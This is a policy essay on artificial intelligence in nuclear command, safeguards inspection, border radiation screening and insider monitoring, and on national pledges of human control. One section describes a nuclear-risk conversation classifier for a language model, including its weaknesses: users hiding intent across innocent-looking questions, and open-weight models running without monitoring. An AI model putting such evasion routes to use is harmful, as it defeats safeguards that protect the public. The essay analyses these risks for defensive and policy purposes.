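Officials often defend AI in nuclear command by saying that a person makes the decision. General Cotton told the Senate in 2025 that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". This is a clear limit, and a program that cannot launch weapons cannot start a nuclear war by itself. But the limit only covers who decides, and an accountable person can still act on false information.

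That problem grows as commanders use AI more widely. Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret huge streams of data. He did not say which nuclear functions used these tools. The speech warns that greater speed could weaken human oversight of plans as well as decisions.

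Shaw and colleagues report concern among advisers to the Nuclear Threat Initiative that keeping a human in the loop "may be a necessary but insufficient approach". They add that an enemy could use AI to send nuclear personnel individually tailored lies or threats through private messages that their employers do not monitor. An officer with access to every official sensor could still be deceived or afraid. Shanahan also considers human launch decisions necessary but insufficient, so he wants analysts to disclose their use of generative AI.

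Another position is that human judgment is a hazard, so machines should restrain it. The *Vincennes* case supports this, because the ship's system had the correct information. A program could, for example, warn officers that a radar had detected nothing, or that an aircraft they thought was descending was actually climbing. Such a program would be safest if it could warn against an attack but not recommend or order one, because its mistakes would then cause delay instead of a launch.

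Delay can also be harmful. An unnecessary machine objection might waste an hour in a crisis that lasts days, but during a missile attack it could prevent a valid order from going out. An enemy might even try to trigger such an objection. Together, the Patriot and *Vincennes* cases support the view that human control is necessary but insufficient, and that machine objections are most useful when leaders have time to investigate them.

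### The president's sole authority

The two-person rule has no equivalent for the president's decision to use nuclear weapons, though officials have sometimes improvised one. In 1974, during the last days of the Nixon presidency, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to consult him before carrying out unusual orders from the White House, though he had no legal power to veto a nuclear order. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told a Senate committee in 2017 that officers could refuse an illegal order, but when a senator asked what would happen next, he said he did not know exactly. Refusing illegal orders also would not guard against a legal order that was a terrible mistake.

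Supporters of sole authority argue that an attack may leave no time for a second person to decide, and that an enemy could block retaliation by killing or isolating that person. They also object to letting an unelected official overrule an elected president. These arguments are strongest for retaliation. When the United States is considering nuclear first use, it usually has more control over the timing, so a delay for a second judgment is less dangerous.

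Most reform proposals therefore focus on first use. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu proposed a law that would require Congress to declare war and expressly authorize a nuclear first strike. In 2018 the scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed a faster check. The defense secretary would certify that an order was authentic and the attorney general that it was legal, but neither would have to certify that it was wise.

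The president can also fire both officials at will, which makes refusal harder. By the earlier arithmetic, a second person greatly reduces errors only if they judge independently. If the president and the defense secretary read the same AI-written summary, requiring both to approve may add little protection.

### Designs that make checking easier

Showing raw data beside an assessment, as happened during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, helps only people who can interpret the data. It would therefore help a radar officer more than a president.

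Too much information can also hide a problem. In 2009, ice caused inconsistent speed readings on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot switched off. The crew then stalled the plane, and it crashed into the Atlantic. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that the number of alerts made it very hard for the pilots to understand what was happening. A missile-warning display should therefore show a few independent readings that could prove the assessment wrong, such as whether each radar can see the supposed missile.

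Displaying uncertainty may help officers decide which assessments to question. The cadets' response to information about testing suggests that trained users pay attention to such signals. But a percentage will mislead them if the program is badly calibrated. According to Kahn and colleagues, a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti found that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, and that the best designs encourage people to verify the output themselves.

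Separate teams provide stronger protection when one team forms its view without seeing the program's output. This comes closest to the 1 percent case in the example above. But this arrangement requires more staff, and the military often adopts AI so that it needs fewer people. Kahn and colleagues report that, with AI, 20 people in one US Army unit did targeting work that had required more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. The two teams also need different data, or the same faulty sensor will mislead both.

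People stop checking a machine that is nearly always right. Training with faulty outputs addresses this problem. A review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Hawley recommends giving crews "tough cases" instead of routine drills, so that they learn when to trust a system and when to question it.

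Suppose an officer reviews 1,000 assessments a year and the program gets one wrong. Instructors could add 20 deliberate errors, about one every two or three weeks, and measure how many the officer caught. By the rule of three, an officer who caught all 20 would probably miss fewer than about 15 percent of similar errors. Lowering that limit to 5 percent would require the officer to catch 60 out of 60.

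Instructors should run these exercises on separate simulators, because fake attacks in a live warning system could cause another false alarm like the one in November 1979. Officers who know they are in a simulator may be more alert than usual, so their scores could overstate how well they normally perform. They would also still struggle with new kinds of error. After 2003 the Army taught Patriot crews to question the system's identifications, but Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when crews met unfamiliar situations.

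## Guarding nuclear material and inspecting nuclear sites

Guards, customs officers and nuclear inspectors have much the same problem as Patriot crews. They watch for a rare event, and almost everything their equipment detects is harmless. Their work covers three tasks:

- *Physical protection* prevents theft and sabotage at nuclear sites. The opponent may be an outsider or an employee.
- *Border screening* looks for smuggled material that has already escaped a government's control.
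- *Safeguards* verify that declared material stays in peaceful use. The opponent is the state itself, which often owns the site and oversees its guards.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna applies safeguards around the world. States declare their nuclear material, and inspectors compare the declarations with what they count and measure. Between visits, seals and cameras help show whether anyone has moved the material. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, checked more than 24,000 seals, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

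If inspectors find a significant inconsistency, the agency normally starts by asking the state to explain it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that the agency can then repeat its measurements, sometimes while the operator halts a production line, or request access to places it does not normally inspect.

### Reviewing surveillance video

The agency's usual review software flags any movement in front of a camera, which leaves inspectors with hours of irrelevant footage. Researchers have therefore trained programs to recognise the objects that matter, such as the heavy casks that hold spent reactor fuel. Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning Systems for Increased Safeguards Surveillance Review Productivity*, report a mean average precision of 92.9 percent on 475 images. This score combines the share of flagged objects that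 are casks with the share of casks the program finds, across all settings of its threshold, so it is not the percentage of casks found. The program needed only about 1,900 training images, according to *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review*.

A later version tracks casks as they move from cooling ponds to dry storage at plants with CANDU reactors, a Canadian design. Thomas, Pollack and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System*, found it far more accurate than motion detection. The system can also fill in a draft report of the events it finds. This saves time, but the inspector sees the program's answer before forming their own.

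*Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) describes how inspectors at Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, train their own programs to pick out relevant surveillance images. Each camera and area of interest has a separate model, because objects and activities vary so much between sites. A large vision model already trained on other pictures extracts the features of each image, and a small classifier learns from the inspectors' labels which images are relevant. The software prompts inspectors to label the images that would help training most, then copies those labels to similar images.

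In one six-month period, the tool cut the number of events for close manual review from 700 to 11, according to *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. The centre says the tool still finds "everything that matters", but its announcement gives no miss rate, and 11 events would be too few to establish one. Even if all 11 were relevant and the tool had missed none, its true miss rate could be as high as about 24 percent. Inspectors could check a random sample of the 689 discarded events, but even if a sample of 100 contained nothing relevant, the rest could still include up to about 18 relevant events.

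In *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues tested how people work with such tools. Participants looked for a letter T among similar shapes on a cloudy grey background, while a simulated program drew boxes around what it supposedly recognised as a T. Without the boxes, participants were right 79 percent of the time. The boxes improved their accuracy even when the program was right only half the time, and more accurate programs helped more. But as the program improved, people caught fewer of its remaining mistakes.

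People had most trouble with targets the program had missed. They could check a box at a glance, but they had to search the whole picture to find unmarked targets, and they often overlooked more than half of them. In another test, participants looked for nuclear-style cooling towers in photographs. Novices did worse with wrong advice than with no advice, while a small group of nuclear specialists did not.

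Gastelum and her co-authors recommend setting such programs to flag too much rather than too little. Euratom's reduction from 700 events to 11 seems to do the opposite. It saves a great deal of labour, but inspectors who look only at the 11 events will not see anything the program missed.

### Satellite images, public information and measurements

*Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), the IAEA's report on a workshop with 30 outside specialists, says that AI already helps the agency's staff find and rank relevant public information. The report rules out letting AI replace inspectors or recommend conclusions about a state. It considers invented answers unavoidable in current language models and notes that smaller, simpler programs are sometimes better at specific tasks. It recommends that the agency develop its own tests for programs that analyze satellite images, under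 the conditions in which analysts would use them.

Newer programs let analysts search pictures by typing a description. *FatCat* (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026) describes running such a program overnight on images from a training exercise and showing participants the results on the last day. The participants liked it, but their approval doesn't measure how many relevant objects it found.

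Machine learning can also estimate the composition of radioactive material from the gamma rays it emits. In *Machine Learning technique for isotopic determination of radioisotopes using HPGe γ-ray spectra* (2023), programs trained only on spheres did significantly worse on cylinders. Inspectors often do not know the shape of the material or what surrounds it, so a program that does well in a laboratory may be less accurate on a container at a real site.

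Software cannot make up for inspectors losing access to nuclear sites. The Brazilian news report *AIEA estima que capacidade de energia nuclear pode mais que triplicar* (2026) quotes the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, as saying in September 2026 that inspectors had done no field verification in Iran for more than six months, apart from one inspection at the Bushehr power plant in June. Satellites can photograph the buildings but cannot count or weigh the material inside.

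### Radiation alarms at borders

American ports and border crossings had 1,250 radiation portal monitors in October 2020, according to the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (DHS OIG, 2022). Each vehicle or container passes between two panels of sensors. If the sensors measure radiation above a set level, the monitor sounds an alarm, and an officer has to identify the source and decide whether it is a threat.

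More than 100 million vehicles pass through these ports each year, according to GAO. As with missile warning, nearly every alarm has a harmless cause. Granite, tiles and some fertilizers are naturally radioactive and set off "nuisance alarms".

New software settings from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory cut these alarms by an average of 78 percent at seaports and 44 percent at land crossings, according to Nextgov's *Lab reduces false radiation alarms at ports* (2016). By 2022 customs officials had added machine-learning software to at least 60 monitors at seaports. HSToday cites officials who say this software reduced nuisance alarms tenfold at one port.

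New hardware did less well. Replacement monitors meant to reduce nuisance alarms produced more of them in tests than the existing monitors, according to GAO's *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2022). Customs officials partly blamed a requirement to detect threats they considered improbable. The department later dropped a planned second phase of the replacement programme.

A monitor may raise fewer nuisance alarms because it detects less, so testers also have to measure detection with real samples. They may run only a few trials, and in 2008 GAO criticised a report on advanced monitors for relying on too few. Satellite Today (2008) reported that if a monitor correctly identifies nuclear material in five tests out of five, testers can conclude only that it would do so at least about 60 percent of the time. The department strongly disagreed with GAO's report.

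Software can also learn what ordinary radiation looks like in a city. Hoteling, Moore and colleagues (2021) collected readings from sensors on traffic signals in Northern Virginia for about fifteen months. They analysed some of the unusual readings by hand and used them to train programs that sorted the remaining 50,000. The IAEA offers customs officers a phone app called TRACE, which helps them judge whether goods such as ceramics could explain a radiation alarm.

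When nuclear material is seized, investigators want to know where it came from. Open Nuclear Network describes a university study in which machine learning matched separated plutonium to one of nine reactor types with high accuracy.

### Watching for insiders

An employee with a badge can pass many of the barriers that stop an outsider. In August 2014 someone at the Doel nuclear plant in Belgium drained the lubricating oil from a steam turbine, which badly damaged it. Investigators suspected an insider but did not find the culprit.

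Monitoring software looks for departures from a worker's normal pattern, such as entering a room at an odd hour or copying unusual files. Suppose a site has 2,000 workers and one is planning a theft. A program that flags 90 percent of thieves and 1 percent of honest workers each month would flag about 20 honest people and probably the thief. Security staff could investigate 21 people once, but if they had to clear 20 innocent colleagues every month, they might start dismissing the warnings, and workers might come to resent the program.

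Operators publish little about how well programs detect unusual behavior by staff, and there are few known cases of nuclear theft or sabotage on which to train them. A patient insider could also change habits slowly enough for the program to classify each change as normal. The two-person rule is more robust in this respect because it does not depend on guessing who the thief is.

Monitoring programs are themselves targets for sabotage. The IAEA has started a research project on protecting AI at nuclear facilities from threats such as data manipulation, according to Digital Watch's *IAEA launches initiative to protect AI in nuclear facilities*.

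### Where to put the guards

A security game is a model of how to divide limited protection among several targets, as in the earlier example of a patrol and two depots. Suppose one guard has to protect a vault worth 10 to an attacker and a laboratory worth 5, and an attacker who meets the guard gains nothing. If the guard is at the vault with probability p, the attacker's expected gains are

Vault: 10 × (1 − p)

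Laboratory: 5 × p

As in that example, the guard does best by making the attacker's two expected gains equal, which happens when p is 2/3. The guard then spends one-third of the time at the laboratory, and the attacker has an expected gain of 3.33 at either site.

| Guard's schedule | Attacker's expected gain at the vault | Attacker's expected gain at the laboratory | Attacker's best result |
|---|---|---|---|
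| Always at the vault | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| At random, half the time at each | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| At random, two-thirds of the time at the vault | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Two nights at the vault, then one at the laboratory, repeated | 10 every third night | 5 on the other nights | 10 |

The repeating schedule also puts the guard at the vault two-thirds of the time, but an attacker who has learned the pattern can rob the vault on the one night it is unguarded. If the guard's location were chosen at random, an attacker could watch for months and learn only how often the guard is at the vault.

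These figures assume that the attacker loses nothing by being captured, which may be true of a suicidal terrorist. If capture counted as a loss of 10 and the guard protected the vault 60 percent of the time, the attacker would lose an average of 2 by attacking the vault and 1 by attacking the laboratory. A single guard could then deter a rational attacker from both sites.

The calculation also depends on knowing what the attacker wants. If the attacker valued the laboratory at 10 as well, attacking it would bring an expected gain of 6.67 under the two-thirds schedule, whereas an even split would have limited the attacker's expected gain to 5.

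No responsible operator would leave a vault of weapons-usable material unguarded a third of the time, so in practice the theory is useful for deciding where to send extra patrols and when to search people or vehicles. In 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program based on it to choose when and where to set up checkpoints and send dog patrols.

### When to inspect

Melvin Dresher, who helped devise the Prisoner's Dilemma, applied game theory to arms control at RAND in 1962. In his game, an inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods to inspect. The other side can cheat once, and an inspection catches the cheating only if both happen in the same period. The inspector scores 1 for catching the cheating, −1 for missing it, and 0 if the other side never cheats.

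Suppose there are two periods and one inspection. If the inspector follows a known schedule, the other side cheats in the period without an inspection, and the inspector scores −1. The inspector does better by inspecting in the first period with probability 1/3 and otherwise saving the inspection for the second. If the other side cheats at once, the inspector's average score is

1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (−1) = −1/3

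If the other side waits, it can cheat safely only when the inspector has already used the inspection. This happens a third of the time, so the average is again −1/3. Random timing cuts the inspector's expected loss by two-thirds without adding an inspection.

The inspector does better with more inspections, but one or two are not enough for a long game. Over twelve monthly periods, the inspector's average score in Dresher's solution is −0.85 with one inspection, −0.55 with three and −0.18 with six.

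Dresher treated inspection as a game in which one side's loss is always the other's gain. In safeguards, however, both the inspectors and the state may prefer compliance to a detected violation. *Inspection Games*, a 2002 handbook chapter by Rudolf Avenhaus, Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir, surveys models of this kind. In these models, inspections cost money, so an inspector who was sure that a state would comply would have no reason to inspect, and the state could then cheat.

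The inspector can avoid this problem by committing in advance to a random inspection rate. If a state would gain 1 from undetected cheating and lose 9 if caught, it has no reason to cheat once the chance of detection exceeds 10 percent. This threshold is G/(G + L), the same as for nuclear deterrence, with detection in place of retaliation. The commitment has to be believable, and writing inspection rights into a treaty helps make it so.

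Inspectors also want to find a diversion quickly. Suppose they always inspect at the end of the year and can make one extra visit before then, and each visit reveals any earlier diversion. If the extra visit is always at midyear, a state that diverts material just after an inspection has six months before discovery. Inspectors can instead choose a random date in roughly the first seven and a half months, with later dates more likely. If they choose the best probabilities, discovery takes at most about 4.4 months on average, whenever the state diverts the material.

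Real inspections are harder than these games because measurements are never exact, so even an honest state's records will not match its measured material perfectly. Inspectors must choose how large a discrepancy should trigger an alarm, which involves the same trade-off between false alarms and missed events as missile warning. Avenhaus and his co-authors include this choice in some of their models.

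### Language models and questions about nuclear weapons

For anyone trying to build a nuclear weapon, nuclear material is usually harder to get than information. Language models could still help them by explaining technical problems or finding scattered sources. Refusing every nuclear question would also deny answers to students, doctors and reactor engineers.

Anthropic worked on this problem with the National Nuclear Security Administration, whose staff spent a year testing the company's models in a secure environment. The staff then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs with a classification level low enough to share. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that separates potentially concerning conversations about nuclear weapons development from harmless ones about subjects such as energy, medicine or policy. The company announced the classifier on 21 August 2025, according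 to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 invented prompts instead of real conversations, to protect users' privacy. The classifier detected 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct.

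Taken together, these percentages mean that about 73 percent of the prompts were concerning. If there were about 300 in all, only about 80 were harmless. By the rule of three, even if none of those 80 were flagged, the true false-flag rate could be nearly 4 percent. Even a 1 percent rate would produce 10,000 false flags in a million harmless conversations.

When Anthropic applied the classifier to part of Claude's real traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about current events, during a period of heavy news about the Middle East. A second program, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately concerning prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. This is weaker evidence that it would catch a user who hides the purpose of a question or spreads it over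 many innocent-looking ones.

Anthropic said it would share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. There is little public evidence of whether those developers have adopted it. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework listed nuclear and radiological risks as a subject for further research, outside the main categories for which it set capability thresholds. The IAEA's workshop report warned that states or companies might use AI in the sensitive stages of producing nuclear material, and called for policymakers and industry to work together to prevent misuse.

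A developer can monitor conversations only on systems that it or its partners run. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, can run it privately without a classifier monitoring the conversations.

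## What states have promised and what could be verified

States have promised, mostly since 2022, to keep people in control of their nuclear command systems. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, check seals and compare their findings with a state's records, but nobody can check in this way whether people still control another state's command system, and no treaty gives anyone the right to try.

### The national pledges

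The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026, lists statements on human control from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states.

| State | Statement | What it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | Joint paper for the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) review conference, August 2022 | "All actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Political |
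| United States | Section 1638 of the defence authorization act, December 2024 | Nuclear safeguards, authentication of orders, and human action in executing the president's decision | Federal law stating a policy |
| United States | National report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | "Informing and executing" the president's decisions | Political |
| China | Public accounts of Xi Jinping's meeting with Joe Biden, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political |
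| Russia | National report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | A "decisive role" for human judgment "in the field of nuclear weapons" | Political |
| India | Statement to the Conference on Disarmament, February 2026 | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Political |
| Pakistan | Comment to the United Nations on military AI | Support for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | Political |

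Seven states can fairly be counted as having accepted the principle of human control, but they have promised different things. Pakistan urged all nuclear-armed states to endorse human control without describing its own system. Russia reported on what it says it already does. China's agreement with Biden covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while its November 2025 white paper on arms control refers more generally to human control over "all relevant weapons systems". Only the United States, Britain and France have made pledges about their own forces that also cover the information that reaches a leader. Pakistan endorsed the same wording in the "Blueprint for Action" from a 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul.

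The fact sheet has no entry for Israel or North Korea. Israel does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so a pledge about controlling them would be awkward. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces appears to conflict with such a pledge, since it provides for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. The law does not specify whether a machine or an officer with standing orders would launch the strike.

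None of the international statements is a treaty, and a new government could drop any of them. The American provision is harder to change and, as the encyclopedia article *Nuclear command and control* notes, has the force of federal law. But Congress wrote only that AI efforts "should not compromise" the protections it listed, and did not ban any particular system.

The wording of the American pledge has also changed slightly. In October 2022 the Biden administration promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. In May 2026 the Trump administration promised a human in the loop "in all cases", but left out the reference to all critical actions. A system with only one person between the sensors and the president might satisfy the newer wording but not the older. The change may just be a matter of drafting.

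In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn't know that yet* (2026), he also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons so that AI respects the chain of command. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* criticises American policy for not addressing how general rules on civilian and military AI apply to nuclear command.

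### United Nations resolutions and voluntary guidelines

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command systems. The non-binding resolution urges nuclear-armed states to publish and implement policies under which these systems remain subject to human control and "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

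Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* reports that no nuclear-armed state supported the resolution and that these states objected to vague language that could restrict military development. Pravda.Ru is a weak source, and it describes the resolution as a prohibition, though the text only urges states to act. If its account of the vote is right, governments that accept human control in their own statements were unwilling to support a General Assembly resolution urging them to write it into doctrine.

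Resolution 80/58, also from 2025, set up informal exchanges on military AI in general. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, called them inconclusive in a July 2026 speech. He also said that the State Department's first draft of a political declaration on military AI, in 2023, asked governments to keep human control over actions critical to nuclear decisions, but that the current version has no such passage. He says diplomacy on the declaration has stalled under the Trump administration.

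In comments to the United Nations in December 2024, Russia accepted human control as an important constraint on weapons that use AI, but opposed putting "meaningful human control" and similar phrases into international agreements because international law does not define them. The objection is reasonable up to a point, but it also suits a government that would rather not have its practice judged against a definition.

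### Whether nuclear command was on the agenda in 2026

The NPT review conference ended in spring 2026 without an agreed outcome, for the third time in a row. The United States, Russia and France each addressed human control in their national reports to the conference. According to Kimball, the five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises (those three, China and Britain) removed every passage that would have committed them to start disarmament negotiations. The American delegation said it had proposed talks on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing, but it did not list AI as a topic.

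The same five states also consult in private. Pravda.Ru, citing the Arms Control Association, reports that these consultations cover strategic stability and reducing AI risks. In September, Kimball (2026) wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the nuclear-weapon states had held no sustained discussions on how each would put human control into practice. Both accounts can be true, since the states may raise a subject in private without settling what they will do about it.

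On 25 September 2026, the White House announced a US–China dialogue on "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which differ mainly in China's use of the term "AI". Neither mentions nuclear weapons. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a 10 November speech in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to discuss how to test advanced models before release and how to keep human judgment "firmly in command of this technology". That phrase could include nuclear command, but he did not mention it.

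A more specific agreement seemed possible for a few days in November. Zerkalo.az's *Китай, Россия и США обсуждают контроль над применением ИИ в ядерных арсеналах* relays a South China Morning Post report that American, Russian and Chinese officials were preparing for a summit in Shenzhen. An unnamed source told the newspaper that the officials were focusing on subjects where they could agree, particularly the role of AI in nuclear command and control.

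The three presidents met on 19 November and issued a declaration, printed in People's Daily's *Full text* (2026). Its fourth and last point reaffirms that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration does not mention AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that the declaration gives no timetable for the dialogue, and that President Putin said it would not force anyone to comply. Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good. If the newspaper's source was right, AI in nuclear command was up for discussion before the summit but was left out of the declaration.

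### What the pledges leave open

The main pledges cover different parts of the path from a sensor to a launch.

| Function | Joint paper, 2022 | Biden–Xi, 2024 | Section 1638, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning and assessment | Covered where critical to "informing" a decision | Not covered | Covered only if AI weakens a safeguard |
| Preparing options | Covered where critical to "informing" a decision | Not covered | Covered only if AI weakens a safeguard |
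| Decision to use | Covered | Covered | Assumed to be the president's |
| Authentication and launch | Covered under "executing" | Not covered | Covered |
| AI used to find an enemy's nuclear forces | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The 2022 paper seems by far the broadest, but nobody has defined what a human in the loop means for warning or planning software. The Pentagon's 2012 definition requires a person to select specific targets and authorize the weapon to engage them. A program that summarizes intelligence does not engage targets, so the definition does not cover it. An officer who reads the summary and passes it on might count as the human in the loop, even without the independent evidence and time needed for a meaningful check.

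The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) argues that the main international initiatives do not adequately address decision-support systems or autonomous weapons. The last row of the table may matter as much, because a state could keep every promise listed there while building AI that makes a rival fear for its submarines and plan to fire sooner. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) assesses non-nuclear weapons that use AI and doubts about second-strike forces, as well as the command system itself.

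A promise that humans will decide on nuclear use does not stop false intelligence written by AI from reaching them. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes a close call in spring 2026, during the American operation against Iran, when a false AI-written intelligence report almost led to war between the United States and China. The article gives few details and does not link the episode to any nuclear decision.

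### Proposals to make human control operational

*Arms Control Today*, the Arms Control Association's journal, ran two features on AI in nuclear operations in November 2026. "AI and Nuclear Command" argues that states need cooperative security agreements to turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. "Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration Into Nuclear Weapons Operations" addresses the wider set of uses.

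Kimball's July speech contains a detailed list of such safeguards, which he calls "firebreaks":

- States would keep AI used for early warning physically disconnected from the systems that authorize a launch.
- They would not use AI to choose targets for nuclear war plans, or to change targets during a nuclear war.
- They would report regularly to a standing group of government experts on the AI tools in their command systems and on what they had done to reduce the risks.

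In September he added independent audits. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, in an interview with TASS (*Russian, Chinese, US leaders could agree on new nuclear arms limitation measures*), he proposed technical talks on good practice and a binding declaration on human control.

The first firebreak would require the least change from the nuclear powers, because no government is known to have connected a machine-learning warning system to launch authority. Engineers can also inspect their own wiring. Pravda.Ru lists a related idea, in which intelligence reaches command centres only through "data diodes", devices that let data travel in one direction, with a human operator at each transfer. A diode can stop an intruder from sending data back over the same link, but it would still let through a false assessment sent in the permitted direction.

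The ban on AI in targeting would meet far more resistance, because Strategic Command wants AI to help it prepare new plans within minutes. A compromise might allow software to calculate flight times and damage but not to choose the targets. Even this distinction would be hard to maintain, since planning programs have always recommended which weapons to use on which targets.

Other states would learn little from a vague report to an expert group, but an attacker could use a precise one to identify which program to deceive. States might begin with information that is less useful to an attacker, such as how they train officers to question a program's output or who has to approve a software update.

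### Why software is hard to verify

Cold War arms control relied on counting large objects. Kimball also proposes a freeze on long-range missile launchers and bombers. The United States and Russia each have fewer than 800 of these, and China has about 550. States can check such a freeze by satellite because a missile silo takes months to build and is hard to hide.

Limits on AI in nuclear command would be hard to verify. Satellites cannot photograph software, engineers can copy it in seconds, and a computer that only displays information looks the same from outside as one that can send a launch order. Even a state with nothing to hide would have to keep its software secret, because anyone who could study it might find a way to fool it. The Federation of American Scientists warns that states may have no means of verifying human control of one another's weapons. Lin's five principles for using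 AI in this field, set out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, include recognising that verification is difficult.

Cryptography could solve a small part of the problem. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. A state could give a rival the hash of its launch-control software, and an inspector could later confirm that nobody had altered the software. But the inspector would need access to the computer running it, and would have to trust that no second computer was connected to the missiles. The hash would not show what the software does, and every legitimate update would change it.

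Access to a machine-learning program's code would not be enough for verification either, because engineers cannot reliably predict its behaviour by reading its parameters. Human control also depends above all on how the crew think, and an inspector could watch an officer approve an alert without learning whether the officer had checked anything.

The calculation for nuclear inspections also applies here. If inspectors have a 1 percent chance of detecting a forbidden program, the threat of exposure deters a state only when the harm from being caught would be at least 99 times what the state hopes to gain. A pledge that nobody can verify is therefore likely to last only where states have little wish to break it.

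### Whether unverifiable pledges help

States may have little wish to cheat on a pledge to keep launch decisions in human hands. AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely to hand that decision to a machine. McGuire recalls Pentagon staff who found the idea of such a promise odd, which is at least consistent with this argument in the case of the United States. If a state has almost nothing to gain by cheating, the pledge can survive without inspectors.

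A state that wanted automated retaliation as a deterrent would have to announce the system, because adversaries cannot be deterred by a system they don't know about. The announcement would publicly break the state's promise and do some harm to its standing with allies and neutral states. This argument does not apply to a government that built such a system only to be sure of retaliating, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter.

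A pledge can also be useful at home, even without foreign inspectors. An officer can cite the pledge when objecting to a proposed system, and a legislator can ask how the system complies with it.

Sceptics reply that these promises address the wrong danger. Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, observes that Biden and Xi addressed the question most people think of first, whether leaders would let a machine decide to start a nuclear war. An earlier War on the Rocks article warns that ruling out a machine takeover "does little to reduce the real risks of unintended nuclear launches". AI Frontiers names arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed as ways AI could lead humans to start a war, and each could do so even if a human gives the order.

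A pledge can also reassure a rival more than it should. Suppose officials think there is a 10 percent chance that another state plans to automate its launch decision. If every state without such a plan signs a pledge, and 80 percent of states with such a plan also sign, a signature lowers the chance only to about 8 percent. Treating the signature as proof that no plan exists would be a serious mistake, though a refusal to sign would be alarming.

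The case for pledges is therefore good for launch authority but much weaker for warning and planning. Militaries expect real advantages from AI in warning and planning, so they would be more tempted to interpret a promise loosely, and this would be no easier to detect. The pledges do the most harm if governments cite them as evidence of having dealt with warning and planning too.

### Building confidence without inspecting code

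Diplomats have long reduced nuclear danger without full verification. Confidence-building measures, for example, are voluntary steps that help rivals understand each other's actions.

| Measure | What a rival can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | What a government will commit to in public | It can break the promise in secret |
| Exchange on practice | How the other side tests software and trains its officers | The answers may be false, or expose a weakness |
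| Demonstration | What one version did on one day | The version in service may differ |
| Incident channel | The other side's explanation of an event | An attacker could send the same explanation |
| Launch notification | The time and place of a planned missile test | It does not cover accidents |
| Longer decision time | Little, unless the change is visible in the forces | It may weaken deterrence if the forces are vulnerable |

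States now have a possible venue for exchanges on practice. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research set up a centre on AI, peace and security in summer 2026, with money from all five recognised nuclear powers, according to ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026). It planned to launch a forum on military AI in October, although its director was vague about what the forum would do.

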